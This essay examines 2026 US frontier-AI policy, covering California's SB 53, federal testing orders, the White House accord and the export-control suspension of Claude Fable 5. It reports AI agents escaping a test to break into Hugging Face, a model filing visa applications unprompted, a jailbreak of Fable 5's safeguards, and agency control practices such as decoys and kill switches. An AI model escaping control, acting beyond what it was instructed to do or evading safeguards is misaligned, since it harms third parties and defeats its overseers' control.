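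But the developer writes its own framework and can change it. Suppose a company promises not to release a model that gives novices substantial help with biological weapons unless certain safeguards are in place. Its next model gives such help, and the safeguards are not ready. The company can weaken the promise, release the model, and publish the new framework with a justification up to 30 days after the change. If it has described the risk honestly, it has probably complied with SB 53. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued in court that the release was unreasonably dangerous. SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less, since they can be penalized for breaking their promises.

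The penalties are small. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. Bad publicity or a long lawsuit might worry it more than the fine.

The definition of a reportable incident is a bigger weakness. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, which many people would call a loss of control. Under SB 53, however, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An incident can also qualify if it does harm on the scale of a catastrophe, or if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except during a test designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI could therefore reasonably have argued that it did not have to report the incident to California. SB 1047 defined an incident more broadly, to include a model acting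 on its own in a way no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Legislators narrowed the definition in SB 53 to meet opponents' objections, which excluded many of the warning shots that an early-warning system should catch.

Evidence about compliance in the law's first year will be slow to reach the public, because incident reports and internal risk assessments are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish annual summaries starting in 2027, but they will not name companies. Meanwhile, outsiders can compare what developers publish with what they do. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods.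 Disputes over the meaning of a developer's own framework are likely to be common under a law of this kind. But because the law requires developers to follow their frameworks, the group could allege a legal violation as well as a broken promise.

On balance, the main effect of these laws is to put risks on record. They probably also reduce risk a little, by protecting employees who speak up and discouraging companies from abandoning precautions. They would reduce it more if an official could act on the information, as the European Commission can by keeping a model off the market.

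### Washington's attempts to override the states

In May 2025, before Wiener added the safety disclosures to SB 53, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas turned the moratorium into a condition for receiving certain federal broadband money. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision from the bill.

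Few of those 99 senators were thinking mainly of frontier models. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had negotiated a shorter moratorium with Cruz and then abandoned it, wanted to preserve state laws that protected children and musicians. In 2023 she had asked Sam Altman about Garth Brooks, which Tabarrok took as a sign that politicians would miss the point of AI safety. Two years later the same concern for musicians helped leave California free to pass SB 53.

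After Congress also declined to put preemption in the annual defence bill, President Donald Trump signed an executive order in December 2025. It directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that may unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or violate the First Amendment, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026). A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the department has to persuade a court. Disclosure laws are vulnerable to First Amendment challenges because American courts limit how far a state can force a company to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and disinformation. SB 53 is probably safer, since it mainly requires companies to disclose facts about testing and security.

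The states kept legislating despite the order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and the Illinois law and two more California laws followed in 2026. In Washington the administration favoured voluntary safeguards. Members of both parties proposed bills that would require audits, incident reports and testing before release. None had become law by late November, as Tam notes in a summary of the American rules.

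Opponents of state regulation argue that fifty legislatures could produce fifty incompatible sets of rules. A model is the same product in Chicago and Los Angeles, and lawyers' fees weigh more on a small company than on Google. Californian legislators would also be deciding for people in Texas who cannot vote them out. And confidential reports about dangerous models would be more likely to leak if more agencies held them.

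This argument is strong against the many state bills on chatbots, hiring and other uses of AI, but much weaker against the frontier laws, which apply mainly to a few rich companies and share most of their definitions. New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer can satisfy all three states by reporting incidents within 72 hours, filing New York's statement and hiring the auditor that Illinois requires. The laws could still diverge, especially if New York's new office writes detailed rules.

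Supporters of state laws reply that nobody else is legislating. When Newsom signed SB 813, McNerney said Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess the risks, and Hochul also cited federal delay to justify her law. Even Newsom's veto message had allowed for a California-only approach in those circumstances. States also produce tested drafts that Congress could copy if an accident suddenly made it want a law.

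A good federal law would be better than either a patchwork of state laws or three similar ones, because it could give one expert agency access to the models and the power to delay a release. The states have left room for such a law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and both California and New York can let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's. The danger is that Congress could still preempt the state rules without replacing them, as the moratorium would have done.

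## The White House: from revoked rules to voluntary testing

Congress has passed no law on frontier models, so federal policy has come mostly from the president, whose orders a successor can revoke. In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered developers to report on their most powerful models. Donald Trump cancelled that order on his first day back in office. Just over sixteen months later, he signed an order inviting developers to let security agencies examine new models before release.

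### Biden's order

Executive Order 14110 covered many subjects, from visas to hospital software, but its strictest rules were for frontier models. Any company that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model had to tell the Commerce Department what it was training, how it protected the weights from theft and what its safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters.

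A president's order normally binds only the government's own staff. To reach private companies, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and collect information about it. Many Republicans objected that Congress had passed the act to get weapons and steel made, not to supervise software. Using the act to collect information was much easier to justify than using it to ban a model's release would have been. No court ruled on the objection before the order ended.

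In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have required quarterly reports, but it did not finish the regulation before Trump took office. The Republican platform had promised to repeal the order, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. A finished regulation would have lasted a little longer, because the new administration would have had to follow a formal procedure to withdraw it.

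The order had more lasting influence outside Washington, because Trump could revoke the order but not the state laws that borrowed from it. California's legislators used its threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047 and again in SB 53, and New York followed.

### What became of CAISI

The Commerce Department founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when Britain was setting up AISI. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release, so that its staff could test them and suggest improvements. These agreements were voluntary and did not depend on Biden's reporting duty, so they could continue without it.

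In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to focus on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to assess foreign models as well as American ones. The British government had renamed its own institute four months earlier and given it similar priorities. Both institutes probably survived because they were useful to politicians who had little interest in AI safety as such.

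CAISI nevertheless became very weak, and its budget is a small fraction of AISI's. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of CAISI's parent institute has also been CAISI's acting director. CAISI stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

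Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently begun to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House will soften findings that embarrass the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring CAISI attention and money. Both could happen, and outsiders would have trouble noticing if someone changed the findings because CAISI no longer publishes them.

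### How the administration changed course

Trump's earlier orders on AI mostly removed regulation or attacked state laws, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* points out. His administration began to reconsider in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic at first gave the model to only about 50 organisations because of its skill at hacking. OpenAI also announced a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. A legal briefing in Mondaq credits the two models with "effectively reshaping the administration's approach to AI policy".

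Mythos was a more persuasive warning than a letter about extinction because officials did not have to believe a forecast. A government engineer can run an attack a model wrote and see whether it works. Such attacks also threatened the government's own computers, along with banks and power companies.

Anthropic's limited release created a further problem because a private company was choosing which organisations could find and fix their security flaws before attackers got a similar tool. Even a government that disliked regulation could want a say in that choice.

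Some officials wanted to review powerful models for national security reasons, while others thought a review would hold back American companies. By May they had drafted an order giving the government up to 90 days with a model. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May but postponed the ceremony. According to CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*, he said he disliked parts of the draft and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

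Trump reportedly changed his mind after calls from technology leaders, including his former AI adviser David Sacks (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). He signed a weaker version on 2 June. It cut the 90 days to 30, though some people in the industry had wanted 14 (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

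### How the June order works

The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) 60 days to design a voluntary testing framework. A participating developer submits a model, and the agencies measure its hacking abilities with a classified benchmark. The NSA director then decides whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

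If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company. During this time the developer and the government can also choose "trusted partners", such as banks or electricity companies, to receive the model early and use it to find flaws in their own systems. The order separately directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can check reported flaws and decide which to repair first.

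Keeping the benchmark secret is reasonable because publishing it could show an attacker which abilities matter most. But secrecy also prevents developers from knowing in advance whether their models will qualify, and the public from knowing whether the NSA has set the threshold too high for any model to meet.

The choice of partners is more worrying. Mondaq notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing them. Early access to a model like Mythos could save a bank from an expensive break-in and might also give it an advantage over competitors. An administration could use that access to reward its friends, and a company left out would have no published rule to cite in a complaint.

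Thirty days is probably enough to measure what a model can do, since AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced it. Repairs take longer. A 2019 federal directive gave civilian agencies 15 days to fix a critical flaw in an internet-connected system, and a model may find many flaws at once. A small water utility with one technician could need months. The shorter window therefore mainly reduced the government's time for repairs.

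The order also says that nothing in its section on testing authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer could therefore release a model without breaking the order even if the NSA concluded that the model was extremely dangerous. A company that refused to take part would risk bad publicity and closer attention from the security agencies, so Mondaq suspects that participation may be less voluntary than it looks. The clause does not limit the government's other powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration ordered Anthropic to withdraw a model, Claude Fable 5.

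### A secret framework

The agencies finished the framework around the order's deadline. On 3 August an official confirmed that it was complete and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not disclose the framework, what its tests would measure or when companies would start using it. The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

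By early December there was no public sign that the NSA had designated any model. That is only weak evidence that the framework is not in use, because the process is classified and a developer might prefer to keep a designation quiet.

The best evidence of testing is indirect. In September, Washington's policy was to see every new frontier model before AISI did. This suggests that American agencies expected early access and that the companies were at least partly cooperating. But nobody outside the government knows whether the tests followed the August framework or led a developer to change anything.

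The same policy also did some harm by keeping an experienced team of testers away from the models. If American agencies tested Mythos 5.1 well, the loss may have been small, but they have published nothing that would let anyone check.

### Why hacking, and not loss of control

One explanation for the June order is that federal agencies were already responsible for defending against hacking. The NSA, CISA and the Treasury had staff with security clearances, budgets, and a duty to protect government networks and banks. When Mythos appeared, they could ask the president for access to it without having to persuade him of a new theory of what AI might do. No agency was responsible for stopping an AI system from escaping its developer's control, so nobody of similar rank was pressing for action on that risk.

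The text of the order fits this explanation well. Its benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, and the NSA's director makes the decision. CAISI, the one federal body set up to test AI models, leads no part of the process. BGR notes that the May draft left the commerce secretary, who oversees CAISI, off the list of officials to consult, and that the signed version added him.

But a mandate cannot have been enough by itself. The government has agencies responsible for defence against biological weapons, and developers' own tests raised concerns about those weapons in 2025. Trump did not respond by ordering tests of models for that danger, and the June 2026 benchmark does not measure it. The security agencies were also responsible for cyber defence throughout 2025, while the administration was removing rules.

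April was different because Mythos found real flaws in software that people were using. Nobody can safely run a similar demonstration to show that a model helps make a pathogen. The agencies' existing duties explain who took charge and why the order is so narrow, while Mythos explains the timing. This suggests that, for people who want governments to act on loss of control, a demonstration officials can repeat may be more useful than another forecast, and that someone in government needs to be responsible for acting on the demonstration.

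Company pressure is a good explanation for the order's weakness. The cut from 90 days to 30, the clause against licensing, and the calls that reportedly preceded the delay all support it. But Trump's own explanation, the race with China, would have led to the same changes, and he may simply have agreed with the callers. Neither explains why he signed an order at all, since companies that wanted to avoid review would have been better off without one.

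Opinion in the Republican Party probably mattered less in June than later. Senators who voted to protect state laws in 2025 were thinking mostly of children and musicians. The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026 voters were pressing lawmakers to curb AI because they feared for their jobs and society. An order about software flaws did little to address either fear.

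### The companies ask for rules

On 9 September, after the Hugging Face break-in and several other incidents became public, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on AI safety. Three days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted independent evaluators to work inside the companies, the industry to coordinate how fast it develops new models, and governments to cooperate worldwide.

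Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whether or not its competitors did. Sam Altman agreed with the essay and made the same promise for OpenAI, and Elon Musk also supported Amodei.

Trump repeatedly called warnings about AI a hoax and said "negative forces" were behind them, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), suspected the companies of "moat digging". A business's moat is anything that protects its profits from competitors, and a costly regulation can be one.

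The suspicion is reasonable, as Stigler's example of road hauliers shows. It applies most to Amodei's proposal to coordinate the pace of development. If the leading companies agreed to slow down and everyone else had to follow, a newcomer would find it very hard to catch up. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to produce less, although it was not designed to deal with dangerous software.

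OpenAI's request could also serve its interests, since a mild national law that overrode the three state laws would save it trouble.

Other facts count against Ferguson's theory. Musk backed Amodei although xAI was not in the lead, and a company that is behind gains little from preserving the existing order. OpenAI asked for more funding for CAISI, which tests OpenAI's own models. Rules can also spare small companies. The state laws place most of their duties on the richest developers, and a new competitor rich enough to train a frontier model can afford an auditor.

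The companies' motives were probably mixed. Ferguson's suspicion is a good reason to look closely at any bill they help write, but it does little to justify passing none. Without a law, the public depends on promises the companies can abandon. The Associated Press notes that Anthropic and OpenAI can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them.

### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump gave technology executives lunch at the White House. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred name for all artificial intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) sets out four commitments. Each company will:

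- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release, and prevent them from hacking other systems
- have an internal team check that these controls work and that someone fixes any faults
- hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check them as well
- give an independent committee of its board the reports from both, and the job of seeing that the company acts on them.

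The accord goes further than the June order by covering biological and chemical dangers and by applying while a company is still training a model, a stage at which the EU's powers are in dispute. It also includes outside evaluators, one of Amodei's three requests, but it does not slow AI development.

None of this legally binds the companies, and they choose their own auditors. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that Trump has ruled out federal regulation, though the accord says it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law. Arnold & Porter point out that a company that breaks a public promise could face a case for deceptive practices. If it has misled its shareholders, it could also face one from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. Customers and insurers might also come to expect the same controls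 from companies that did not sign.

The executive order that Trump signed the same day, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, places no duties on companies. It tells federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence" in most documents, which is why CAISI has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition. If Congress adopted a narrower one, some systems could fall outside existing laws.

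The president had called the warnings a hoax before he sponsored an accord about them. The Associated Press places his change of policy after an Anthropic engineer resigned and warned publicly about AI, at a time of growing public anxiety. With voters worried and elections a few weeks away, an accord let him respond without a rule that his allies in the industry opposed. Public opinion explains more here than the duties of any agency.

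### Jay Clayton's task force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new body called the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer who ran the SEC during Trump's first term and has never worked in technology. According to The Korea Times, he told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and that being first would help the United States deal with the other risks.

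This is the racing attitude that Karnofsky worried about in 2023. A lead makes people safer only if the country that holds it is willing to use it to slow down when a model looks dangerous, and Clayton has not said when the United States would do so.

His first action was stricter than this suggests. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) reports that the task force told companies to report rogue behaviour by their AI systems and correct it immediately. According to a State Department spokesman, the task force did this because an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test. The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

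The warning does not seem to have created a legal duty, since under its charter, the task force will reportedly consider whether the law should require companies to report hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the task force's report is due within 120 days, or around February 2027, and will also cover the consequences of too much regulation. Sacks, whose calls reportedly helped delay the June order, is one of the task force's outside members.

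### Guidance on rogue agents

On 16 October CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent breaks through limits its operator set by taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. The definition excludes cases where an outsider tricks the agent into misbehaving.

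National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the computer system is the target in an ordinary cybersecurity incident, while the AI system is the source of the trouble in a control incident. For example, an agent that makes a payment without permission could cause a control incident without hacking anything.

The agencies advise companies to expect that AI agents will often find gaps in their defences. They say a company should let an agent reach only a short list of approved network addresses, plant decoys that reveal when it has gone where it isn't allowed, and be able to shut it down quickly. They also advise companies to begin or resume a training run only when senior managers are satisfied with the risk. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies also ask companies to tell CAISI and the NSA about control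 incidents and near misses.

Three months after the break-in at Hugging Face, security agencies had defined loss of control and claimed a part in handling it. This is evidence against a strict version of the idea that the problem lay outside their duties. But the break-in was also a cyberattack, which made it easier for them to take an interest. They might not have got involved if an agent had deceived its developer without accessing anyone else's computers.

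The federal definition is also better than California's because it would almost certainly cover the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI could argue it did not have to report under SB 53. But the federal agencies can only ask companies to report, while California can penalise them for failing to do so.

### Deadlines without penalties

On 3 December the task force met the six companies to discuss the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have their board committees meet by then. The auditors would start more than a year before Illinois begins to require them.

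Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the companies will coordinate this work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Auditors need a standard to check a company against, and here the companies will have written it. It would be foolish to leave them out, since they understand their systems better than anyone else, but letting them write the standard is how capture without bribery begins. CAISI could give the government its own view of what a good standard is, but it has no permanent head and little money.

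It is doubtful that any of this will last. A later president can revoke the June order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's, and can dissolve the task force. Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, criticised the task force for lacking a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. The NSA's tests are more likely to continue, because the agency will want to keep seeing powerful new models before foreign spies do.

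On 10 November Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill that would make NSA review of AI models compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days, extendable by 30, to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The bill would give officials most of the review time that the May draft had offered. It would also let them delay a release, which the June order ruled out. It does not list loss of control among the dangers to be reviewed.

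## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Ten days after Trump signed the June order on voluntary testing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that night. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, no government had previously caused a company to suspend general access to a model.

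### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that blocked most requests about hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a few trusted organisations for cyber defence.

Within days, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The White House learned of this, reportedly through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, a summary of press reports, says that Dario Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing it. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent,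 told him he was making a "bad decision".

At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required the company to get a licence before giving access to the models to anyone who was neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident, wherever they lived, including some of its own staff. The order did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all of them. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Both models were off by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, which opposed the order.

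In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The letter left Fable 5 barred, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day.

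Published accounts of the suspension's length range from two to three weeks. The controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June. The public lost access to Fable 5 for about 19 days, and the approved organisations lost access to Mythos 5 for about two weeks.

### Why using a model could count as an export

American export law covers information as well as goods. If a company in California shows controlled technical drawings to an Iranian engineer in its office, the law can treat this as a "deemed export" to Iran. Lutnick's letter applied the same idea to foreigners' use of an AI model.

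The Commerce Secretary could act under existing law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already let his department put interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. It can impose such a requirement on a single company by sending a private "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and requires no public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the department had already used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

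The law fits the weights of a model fairly well, but people who use Fable 5 never receive the weights. They send questions to Anthropic's computers and get answers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that using software remotely was not an export if the user received no technology or source code, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. The rule on military intelligence also applies only to certain countries, whereas the letter required Anthropic to have a licence for a Canadian accountant as well as for a Russian intelligence officer.

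The government's best reply is that access to a model can give away some of the technology behind it through distillation, in which someone trains another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this would persuade a court. The rule on deemed exports already exempts programs in the form companies usually sell, which only machines can read, even though experts can sometimes work out the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that a particular answer might count as controlled technology if it were necessary for, say, building equipment for cyberattacks. This would be a better reason to block dangerous answers than to block the whole model.

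Anthropic received very little procedural protection. Officials had raised their concerns before sending the letter, but Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that no such review was required. The 2018 act also exempts export decisions from the law under which people normally challenge federal agencies in court, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

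A customer with employees in Canada made such a challenge on 23 June. Five days earlier, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had asked Lutnick what evidence he had, what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted, and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). A company would normally expect to know all of this when a licensing requirement takes effect.

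### How serious the bypass was

Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated a bypass that made Fable 5 work as a cyber weapon. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports similar criticism from a senior official. The Executive Brief adds that the White House had shown Amazon's findings to the National Security Agency and that officials felt they had "proof".

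Anthropic was a party to the dispute and was preparing to go public, so it had strong reasons to play down the problem. On 12 June it said that the bypass had revealed only a few minor software flaws, all already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later described tests in which less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smallest.

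Independent opinion mostly favoured Anthropic on this point, though few outsiders had seen the evidence. The security researcher Katie Moussouris thought the supposed bypass was ordinary defensive work, according to the software developer and blogger Willison (2026). *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats the severity as unresolved. It also notes that, by Anthropic's own account, AISI had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within hours in single exchanges and within days in longer automated tasks. Anthropic said that nobody had found a single method that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities, but it had never claimed that the safeguards were unbreakable.

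When members of Congress asked who had assessed the risk, Kessler pointed to CAISI. But Anthropic, the only source for what CAISI thought, says that CAISI tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If this account is accurate, CAISI's work is an odd basis for the order, although strong safeguards can still have a gap.

The comparison with other models is the most useful evidence, because the danger of a bypass depends on what it adds to the tools attackers already have. If Anthropic's results are right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on Friday night could have immediately done the same work with another model. The order also took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to protect important systems, although Amazon's finding concerned the safeguards on Fable 5.

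Officials may not have known this on 12 June. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Loveless, makes the case for stopping access first and settling the technical merits later. That is reasonable when a mistake could let foreign attackers into a power grid, and it justifies a suspension of a few days while government testers try the same requests on other models. But AISI had reported quickly on an earlier Mythos model, so 18 days is hard to justify on this ground.

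### What the order showed about state power

The suspension showed that a government can act quickly against a deployed model. The administration had said it was not introducing licensing, yet within about seven hours it got Anthropic to switch off a product that the company said had reached hundreds of millions of people. To do the same, the European Commission would first have to find a provisional breach of the AI Act, and Britain has no comparable power.

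The order also affected other developers. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to partners the government had approved. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI did so at the government's request but objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Voluntary testing is more credible when a refusal may have consequences, and Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his department had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route in the June order.

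But this power is narrow, because export law restricts access by foreigners. Americans lost Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not distinguish them from foreign users, though Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that a complete shutdown may also have suited Anthropic politically. A developer that could verify nationality could comply with the same letter while an American criminal kept full access. The department also cannot recall weights that a developer has already published. And a rule about foreign users would not stop a company from running a dangerous model internally with American staff, which is where a loss of control might begin.

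The way officials used the power could also make testing worse. Amazon found a flaw, and within days its partner's main product was suspended. Another company that finds a flaw might tell only the developer, or nobody. Developers may give outside testers less access if any successful bypass could lead to a recall. Anthropic argued that such a standard would stop practically all new releases, because no developer can yet make a model that resists every narrow bypass. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and ad hoc.

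So far, Anthropic has not become less cooperative in public. It promised officials more access and set up a programme for researchers to report bypasses. It had strong reasons to, since few investors want shares in a company whose products the government might switch off. A company can be frightened into handing over a model, but fear gives its engineers little reason to point out a fault that government testers have missed.

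The secrecy also gave people reason to suspect the government's motives. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking capabilities. The limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that spite was not the whole explanation, although the government only made a request to OpenAI, whereas it gave Anthropic an order. Officials could have dispelled much of the suspicion by publishing their reasons.

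The order was useful mainly because it was fast, and a government can act fast without the unpredictability that did most of the harm. A statute could let officials suspend a model at once on stated grounds, then require them to test it within days and show their results to a judge. A few days before the letter arrived, Amodei had himself called for a power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism.

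### The settlement

Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. But at exactly 99 per cent, someone who made 100 independent attempts would still have about a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that whatever gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The filter also blocks more harmless requests from programmers.

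The company also promised the government early access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards. It would assign staff to help the testers, report significant bypasses quickly and provide computing power for government research. Lutnick's letter of 26 June records a commitment to work on "protocols and standards" for future releases. He did not promise to give notice or reasons next time.

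Anthropic then published a draft scale for rating bypasses, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Anthropic scale runs from 0 to 4 and asks four things about a bypass:

- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could find it.

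If a bypass adds nothing to existing tools, it scores zero and the scoring stops. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover the flaw at that time would have been serious, but the same bypass would score zero today because every scanner can detect the flaw.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would also score zero, so a company under suspicion has helped write a standard that would clear it. The principle is still sensible, but if several developers release equally dangerous models, a bypass of any one of them adds nothing to what attackers can get from the others, and the score stays low while the danger grows. CNAS proposed similar criteria but wanted CAISI and the NSA to reproduce each bypass, try it on other companies' models and judge the result. That would be better, provided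 CAISI had enough staff to do it.

Anthropic appears to have kept its main promise, since American testers had Mythos 5.1 in September. Outsiders cannot easily check the promises about staff and computing power. Work on the severity scale has been slow, and in late November Anthropic still described it on its page as an early draft.

The government has not made its use of export law on models more predictable. In a November regulation, the Commerce Department formally removed model weights from its list of controlled technologies, ending a Biden-era rule that it had not been enforcing, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The regulation also extended export controls to some remote use of advanced chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as a significant change from the department's earlier advice that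 providing computing power was not an export. The department now claims more authority over remote access than it did before June, but developers still have no published rule for when a model will need a licence.

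## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

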